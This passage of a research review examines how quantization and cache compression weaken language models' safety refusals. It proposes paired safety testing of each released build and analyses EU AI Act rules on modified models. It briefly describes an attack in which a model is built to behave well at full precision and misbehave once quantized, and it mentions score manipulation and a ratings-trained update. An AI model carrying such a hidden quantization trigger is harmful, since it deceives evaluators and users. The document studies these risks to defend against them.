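An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by running the unquantized Llama models and their AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 builds in Transformers with identical tokens. It would report AdvBench and jailbreak results separately, and people would label a sample of replies from every build.

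| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The unquantized model refuses much less in Transformers than in Ollama | software or prompt formatting |
| AWQ and GPTQ lose refusals, but NF4 does not | format |
| All three formats lose refusals, but only on jailbreaks | prompts |
| The losses shrink under human labels | detector |

The missing control is to generate replies from the original models in Transformers. Much of the code already exists, since Kadadekar's 2026 model card for a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B lists a script that generates replies this way.

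### Averages, margins and structured errors

Researchers have proposed three reasons why refusal can change while quality stays level. Xu and colleagues argue that perplexity averages over everything a model represents, whereas refusal depends on a few directions. Others argue that a small disturbance can reverse a decision made by a narrow margin. Kaya and Kennedy and Kennedy emphasise the structure of the error.

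These explanations are largely compatible, as a simple approximation shows. Let m be the margin by which a model prefers refusing a prompt to complying, and let E be the list of changes that compression makes to the weights. If the changes are small,

new margin ≈ m + g · E

where g lists how sensitive the margin is to each weight, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A refusal breaks when the new margin falls below zero.

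Suppose four weights have sensitivities of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and compression changes them by −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1. The margin falls by 0.4, so a refusal with a margin of 0.3 fails and one with a margin of 2 holds. Reversing the signs of the changes keeps the error the same size but raises the margin by 0.4. Shuffling the changes to −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 also keeps the error the same size, but their effects cancel and the margin stays the same.

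Margins therefore show which refusals are at risk, and the structure of the error determines the direction of the shift. Perplexity may not register this shift because it is an averaged measure. Kaya's results fit this account. Mirroring the error reversed the estimated shift, scaling the error changed the shift roughly in proportion, and random errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Margins also help explain why NF4 had little effect on AdvBench refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The original model refused 99.8 percent of those requests, probably by wide margins.

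The real conflict is over whether rounding errors are equal in every direction. Xu and colleagues' theory assumes they are, but such noise alone could not flip 90 percent of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. Their own experiments also suggest the damage is uneven, because compressing the keys alone caused at least 76 percent of it in eight of the nine main models. The rounding errors in the keys were 4 to 87 times as large as those in the values.

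### Why one internal diagnostic worked and others did not

Xu and colleagues report that Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), their measure of how refusal relates to outlier channels, predicts which repair will work. Kadadekar's probes and Kaya's projections did not reliably identify the builds whose behaviour had changed. These findings do not conflict, because PCR is calculated from flipped refusals and helps choose a repair once refusals are known to break. The probes and projections must detect a change from internal activity alone, which is harder.

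PCR's record is also weaker than the headline result suggests. LLaMA-3.1-8B had a PCR of 70 percent, and the prescribed repair was to give each group of 64 channels its own scale. In one validation test, that repair increased flips by 46 percent. Xu and colleagues say this happened because refusal was spread across many layers, but they counted only three of the model's 32 layers as vulnerable.

Kadadekar and Kaya also measured different things. Kadadekar checked whether compression had turned the refusal direction and found that it had barely turned. Kaya measured how far the model's activity had moved along that direction. Suppose a model refuses when its activity along the refusal direction scores above 2, and compression lowers the average score on harmful requests from 3 to 1. Most refusals would disappear even though the direction had not turned.

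Across 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya's measure had a correlation of −0.54 with the change in compliance, just reaching statistical significance. But in the build with double the rounding error, which had the largest change in behaviour, activity moved opposite to the expected direction. In the default 4-bit build, activity moved almost as far in the forced-start test, where compliance did not change, as in the free-start test, where compliance fell by 10 points.

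Timing may be part of the problem. In Xu and colleagues' tests, replies from the compressed Qwen-2.5-7B always diverged from the original model's at the first token, while those from the compressed Mistral-7B diverged anywhere from the 1st token to the 31st. Kaya's projections and Kadadekar's entropy probe examine the model just as its reply begins, so they could miss a model whose replies diverge later. A fair comparison would apply all these diagnostics to the same builds, including some that kept their refusals.

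### Adding safety to the compression objective

Most compression methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs, without giving extra weight to the outputs that matter for safety. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed this objective. Their method, contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ), uses two reference models: the chat model that a team wants to compress, and the pre-trained model from which its developer made it. CAQ adjusts the compressed build to minimise

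L = KL(chat ‖ build) − α · KL(pre-trained ‖ build)

Minimising the first term pulls the build towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second term pushes the build away from the pre-trained model, using the 500 tokens on which the two reference models differ most. The constant α sets the strength of this push, and Wee and colleagues use 0.75. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data.

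The table compares CAQ with OSTQuant, the method on which Wee and colleagues built it. Both store weights and activations in 4 bits.

| Model | Build | Perplexity | Average accuracy, 11 tasks | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | original | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| | OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| | CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | original | 6.94 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
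| | OSTQuant | 7.28 | 60.2 | 48.9 |
| | CAQ | 7.56 | 59.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | original | 7.60 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| | OSTQuant | 8.18 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| | CAQ | 8.23 | 66.4 | 66.8 |

In every model, CAQ has the higher safety score and OSTQuant the lower perplexity, so a team choosing by perplexity would always pick the build with the lower safety score. For LLaMA3.1-8B, OSTQuant would pass Kennedy and Kennedy's limit of 1.15 on the perplexity ratio and CAQ would fail it. The extra safety also comes with lower average accuracy in two of the three models, by 0.6 and 1.1 points.

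Wee and colleagues conclude that perplexity and safety are decoupled, but their results for methods without a safety term suggest otherwise. Across those five or six methods, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high SafetyBench accuracy is 0.94 in both LLaMA models and 1.00 in Qwen2-7B. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so it partly tests general ability and does not measure refusal. Wee and colleagues report only one comparison of refusal, on Qwen2-7B, where AdvBench attacks succeeded least often against CAQ.

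The 2.6-point gain in LLaMA3.1-8B is probably an overestimate, because Wee and colleagues chose α and the number of tokens using the same SafetyBench scores that they report for this model. The score varied unevenly with the number of tokens, between 57.0 and 60.1, and they kept the setting with the highest score. CAQ gained 0.8 and 0.3 points in the other two models.

Fine-tuning a quantized model may need a similar safety term. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that quantized models lose safety much more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision ones, and proposes a training method with an explicit safety objective.

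### Where Goodhart's law applies

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization destroys a relationship between a proxy and a goal. The results from Kadadekar and from Xu and colleagues show a different problem, which is that BERTScore and perplexity can be invalid proxies even when no one optimizes for them. Kadadekar did not select builds for their BERTScores, and Xu and colleagues did not tune caches for perplexity. A team has to replace an invalid proxy, but it may be able to keep a valid one by relying on it less heavily or leaving it out of training.

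A formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi helps separate the two problems. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy between metric and goal, and c the covariance of the goal and the discrepancy. If everything is normally distributed with an average of zero, selecting cases whose metric exceeds a high threshold t gives an average goal of about

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises half as fast as the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the formula for goals that vary more than the discrepancy, but the same arithmetic works more widely. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point the threshold rises. Selection makes the harm larger in this second example, but the proxy was never valid, because the metric and the goal already had a negative covariance, a + c = −0.5, before selection.

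All four variants of Goodhart's law have a counterpart in the cases, although some require a selection step that the researchers did not take.

Wee and colleagues' choice of settings fits the regressional variant, with a safety score as the proxy. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours settings that scored well partly by chance, so the chosen setting will probably do less well elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here, the correction means expecting a new model to gain less than 2.6 points.

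**Extremal.** For comparison, Wee and colleagues also tested a version of the CAQ loss that covers every token. The proxy, distance from the pre-trained model, failed when it was optimized too strongly. As α rose from 0.10 to 0.75, the safety score of LLaMA3.1-8B rose from 58.4 to 59.7. At α = 1 the score fell to 55.7, and perplexity jumped from 10.68 to 69,031.

The cause is probably the objective. Wee and colleagues state that the every-token loss is lowest when the build matches the chat model exactly, but a two-token example shows otherwise. Suppose the chat model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the pre-trained model gives it 0.3. With α = 1, a build that also gives it 0.9 has a loss of −1.03, while a build that gives it 0.99 has a loss of −2.47. The loss keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches 1. Restricting the comparison to 500 tokens kept perplexity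 at 8.43 even at α = 1.

A quality gate could fail in a similar way if a team used it to rank builds. Among the Llama-3.2-1B builds, the GPTQ version has the highest BERTScore but lost the most refusals. In the GGUF builds alone, a high BERTScore might have looked reassuring, because the heavily quantized Q2_K version lost both quality and refusals, as counted by keyword matching.

The GPT-4o update is the closest match to the causal type, because OpenAI trained the model partly on user ratings and then relied on user reactions to judge it. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that the field has in effect optimized compression methods for ARC and MMLU. If so, that would be another case, but its effects on safety are untested.

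The **adversarial** variant needs someone who knows about the check and wants to get past it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered a model that manipulates its own score, and judged the models of 2022 too weak to do so. With quantization, a person can manipulate the result instead. Egashira and colleagues (2024), whose work Kaya describes, showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantizes it. Even a full safety test of the original would miss the attack, because the harmful behaviour appears only in the quantized build.

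## Checking a model after it has been modified

Egashira and colleagues' attack works because people test the original model and then release a quantized copy. Accidental changes go unnoticed for the same reason, so a team has to test the exact build that users will receive. Kaya found nothing else that predicted which builds' behaviour would shift, and reaches the same conclusion in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

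### A paired test

A team can run its quality and safety tests in either order or at the same time, as long as a good result on one cannot excuse a bad result on the other. Poor quality is enough to reject a build, but good quality is not enough to accept one. The experiments above suggest this procedure:

1. Record the build's file, format and measured bits per weight, the program that runs it, the prompt template, the cache format, the sampling temperature and the limit on reply length.
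2. Choose the prompts, and decide how large a change would matter, before seeing any results.
3. Run the quality and safety tests on the original, a control and the new build, with the same prompts for each.
4. Have one judge label all the replies without knowing which build wrote them. People then read the pairs on which the labels differ and a random sample of the rest.
5. Compare the builds prompt by prompt, and report the net shift, its uncertainty and the label churn.
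6. Repeat the test when anything recorded at the start changes.

The measured bits matter because, as Ferrara found, a build's name can misstate how heavily it has been compressed.

The control should show no shift, so any shift it shows roughly indicates the test's own error. An 8-bit build like Kaya's is a convenient control, but 8-bit builds sometimes behave differently from the original model. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the 8-bit SmolLM2-1.7B refused 9 to 10 points more often than the original.

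If the release also changes the software that runs the model, the team needs to test the original model in both the old and new software. Suppose the original model refuses 94 percent of harmful requests in the old software and 84 percent in the new, while the quantized model refuses 60 percent in the new software. The software change then accounts for 10 points of the 34-point drop, and quantization accounts for the other 24.

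Harmless requests help show how a modification has changed a model. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with slightly more jailbreak prompts than the original, though not significantly more. It also refused about 12 percent of harmless requests written in the same style, down from 21 percent. Together, these results suggest the model had become more willing to answer in general. If refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rise, the model may have become more cautious, or it may be producing garbled text that the judge counts as refusal.

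The prompts should also match the intended use. Ferrara recommends including open-ended questions in more than one language. An agent that follows written procedures needs a test like Kennedy and Kennedy's.

A model needs a new test even if only its format changes and its size stays the same. Kaya made two builds of Qwen2.5-3B that each average 5 bits per weight. When the start of the reply was forced, the mlx-lm build continued into harmful content 4.1 percentage points more often than the original model. The Q4_K_M build did so 1.2 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction. This advice applies to weights and not to the attention cache, where one 8-bit format removed many of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals.

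### How many prompts to use

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts whose labels changed. The number of prompts needed is approximately

n = ( z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − d²) )² / d²

where ψ is the label churn and d is the net shift that the team wants to be able to detect. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size d.

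With 15 percent churn and a 5-point shift,

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

About 115 prompts are enough to detect a 10-point shift, because the numerator hardly changes but the denominator is four times as large. Detecting a 3-point shift takes about 1,300 prompts.

Churn of 15 percent is a reasonable starting assumption for a 4-bit build. In Kaya's forced-start test, the default 4-bit builds changed between 8 and 18.5 percent of labels. Detecting a 5-point shift would take about 250 prompts at 8 percent churn and about 560 at 18 percent, which is almost exactly the number Kaya used.

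Giving both builds the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If a team gave the two builds different prompts, and each build refused about half of them, detecting a 5-point difference would take nearly 1,600 prompts per build. A team that tests several outcomes needs more prompts to keep false alarms rare. With three outcomes and a simple correction, the number needed with pairing rises from 470 to about 625. Rewordings of one request do not count as separate prompts, because a model is likely to treat them alike.

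### What "no significant change" means

Suppose a team runs 100 harmful prompts on a model before and after modifying it. The modified model answers 10 prompts that the original refused and refuses 5 that the original answered. Its refusal rate is 5 percentage points lower, but the change is not statistically significant (exact test, p = 0.30). The 95 percent interval runs from a gain of about 2.5 points to a loss of about 12.5, so the modified model could have lost enough refusals to be dangerous without the test detecting it. With 100 prompts and this many changed responses, the test would miss a true 5-point shift about three times in four.

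An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that the builds are equivalent. The team first sets a margin, such as 5 points either way, and calls the builds equivalent only if the whole 90 percent interval for the shift lies inside it. (The interval is 90 percent because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5 percent each.) The table applies both tests to four invented results.

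| Prompts | Refusals lost and gained | Net loss | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 and 5 | 5 | −1.3 to 11.3 | no | no |
| 600 | 45 and 45 | 0 | −2.6 to 2.6 | no | yes |
| 600 | 75 and 15 | 10 | 7.5 to 12.5 | yes | no |
| 5,000 | 425 and 325 | 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 | yes | yes |

Neither of the first two builds changed significantly, but only the second has evidence in its favour. The last build did change, by an amount the team had decided to tolerate.

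In Kaya's results, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B was equivalent to its original in the forced-start test by the judge's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. The smaller set of human labels gave a similar estimate, +0.7 points, but its interval of −9.1 to +10.7 was far too wide to show equivalence.

Small samples can also cause false alarms. Kaya checked the method by adding the 4-bit rounding error to Qwen2.5-3B's 16-bit weights, which should make the modified copy behave like the real 4-bit build. On the first 150 prompts, compliance rose by only 0.7 points in the copy but by 4.7 in the real build, so the check appeared to have failed. On all 562 prompts, the rises were closer, at 4.8 and 6.2 points.

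Showing equivalence within 5 points with 80 percent power takes about 515 prompts if the true shift is zero and churn is 15 percent. A true shift of 2 points raises the requirement to about 1,030 prompts, because the shift is then only 3 points from the edge of the margin.

No formula can set the margin. If a model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, a 5-point drop in its refusal rate means it answers six times as many as before. If it refuses 60 percent, the same drop increases the number it answers by only an eighth.

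### What the tests cost

A refusal test takes little compute. The table gives rough figures for one build, assuming a perplexity text of 300,000 tokens, a refusal test with 470 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and an agent evaluation with 100 tasks of 50 steps each.

| Test | Tokens the model writes | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | almost none |
| Refusal, replies of up to 128 tokens | up to 92,000 | a judge labels 720 replies, and people check a sample |
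| Agent evaluation, 500 tokens per step | 2.5 million | people build the tasks, tools and scoring, then read long records |

Generating a reply is slower than processing existing text because a model produces the reply one token at a time, but software can generate many replies in parallel. Xu and colleagues' longer diagnostic took only about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. A team can also save the original model's replies and reuse them for every later build that runs under the same settings.

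Human labelling is likely to cost more than the computing. With 15 percent churn, the judge would label the original and modified models' replies differently on about 70 of the 470 harmful prompts. Reading those 70 pairs and another 50 would mean 240 replies, or four hours at a minute each.

Long evaluations require much more work. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for designing, debugging, running and analysing most evaluations of severe risks. Much of that work is reusable, so testing a second version of the model should take less time.

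### Using a cheap screen to order the tests

When a team has many builds and limited time, a cheap screen can help it find the failures sooner. The format alone is informative. Kadadekar combined direct safety tests with a cross-check of the labels and rejected 14 of the 45 modified builds:

| Format | Builds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M and above | 16 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 |
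| Q2_K | 6 | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 5 |

A team that tested the AWQ, GPTQ and Q2_K models first would have found 12 of the 14 failures in its first 17 tests. If it had then accepted the rest untested, it would have released the other two failures. The best testing order may also differ for other software, since Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B barely changed on jailbreak prompts.

The same reasoning applies to perplexity, KL divergence and Kadadekar's index of refusal wording. A bad score is a reason to test a build first or discard it. A build with a good score can be tested later, but it still needs its safety test, because a screen that misses even a few failures will miss the same kind every time. Kadadekar uses the index only to send builds to direct testing.

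### What developers and hosts report

Published accounts suggest that safety tests after quantization are uncommon. Kaya writes that people usually check only the capability of a 4-bit copy. Ferrara writes that people apply the original model's evaluation to the compressed build and rarely test it again. Neither surveyed developers, so these are informed impressions rather than measurements.

FriendliAI's page for one of Kadadekar's AWQ builds includes a refusal rate, but Kadadekar studies this problem, so the page is not evidence of what ordinary developers do. OpenAI promised release tests after the GPT-4o update in response to a change in training, not compression.

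Ferrara proposes that safety evaluators always state the precision and configuration they tested. This would take almost no effort and would let users see whether the result applies to the copy they are running.

### The EU's one-third rule

European rules on modified models also rely on proxies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The Commission treats it as an indicative sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

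If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The Commission estimates training compute for some common language models as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, a modifier would therefore have to train it on about 6 trillion more. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used 1,600 examples each. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, that is less than a millionth of the threshold, yet some of those runs removed a third or more of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. Nvidia's Minitron models, which refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, needed about 94 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the threshold. Compressing the attention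 cache involves no training at all.

The rule determines who takes on a provider's legal duties and is not meant to identify unsafe models. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present, and may revise it. In practice, a company can remove most of a model's refusals without becoming its provider.

A provider that compresses its own model is in a different position, because the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its life:

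| Who makes the change | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The provider of a model with systemic risk | Same model. The provider must keep assessing and reducing its risks. |
| The provider of another general-purpose model | Same model. The provider keeps its documents up to date, with some exemptions for open-source models. |
| Another company, below one third of the compute | The company normally does not become a provider. |
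| Another company, above one third | The company becomes a provider, with documentation duties limited to the modification. If the original had systemic risk, it must also assess and reduce the modified model's risks. |

A company that builds a product on a compressed model may still have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes less than a tenth of that, so the chapter would not normally apply to most of the models in these experiments.

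A provider that has signed the Code may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or its provider must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

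The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk are allowed.
- The provider knows of no difference, including in the model's propensities or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

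The provider must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If a model qualifies, the provider does not need to have it independently evaluated or give outside evaluators free access to it. If it qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the routine six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

The benchmark condition does not protect against a drop in refusals. Suppose quantization lowers a model's score on a biology benchmark from 80 to 78 percent and its refusal rate on dangerous biology questions from 99 to 60 percent. The quantized build still meets the benchmark condition, although people can now get far more dangerous help from it. Only the conditions about foreseeable harm and known differences could exclude it.

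Other parts of the Code give a stronger reason to test. The provider's report must describe the versions of a model on the market, including differences in their risks and safeguards, which is hard to do for a compressed version that nobody has tested. If a deliberate change materially alters a model's capabilities or propensities, the provider must update its risk assessment before releasing the change. The Code's examples of such changes are further training, new tools and more computing power during use, but not compression.

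The Code also requires lighter, often automated evaluations at trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies. Poor results can lead to a deeper assessment, which is a sensible way to use a quick test. A provider could make every new compressed version a trigger point, but the Code does not require it.

### Current status of the EU rules

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. The guidelines are not legally binding either, although the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

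The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

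Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask a signatory why it did not retest a compressed version.
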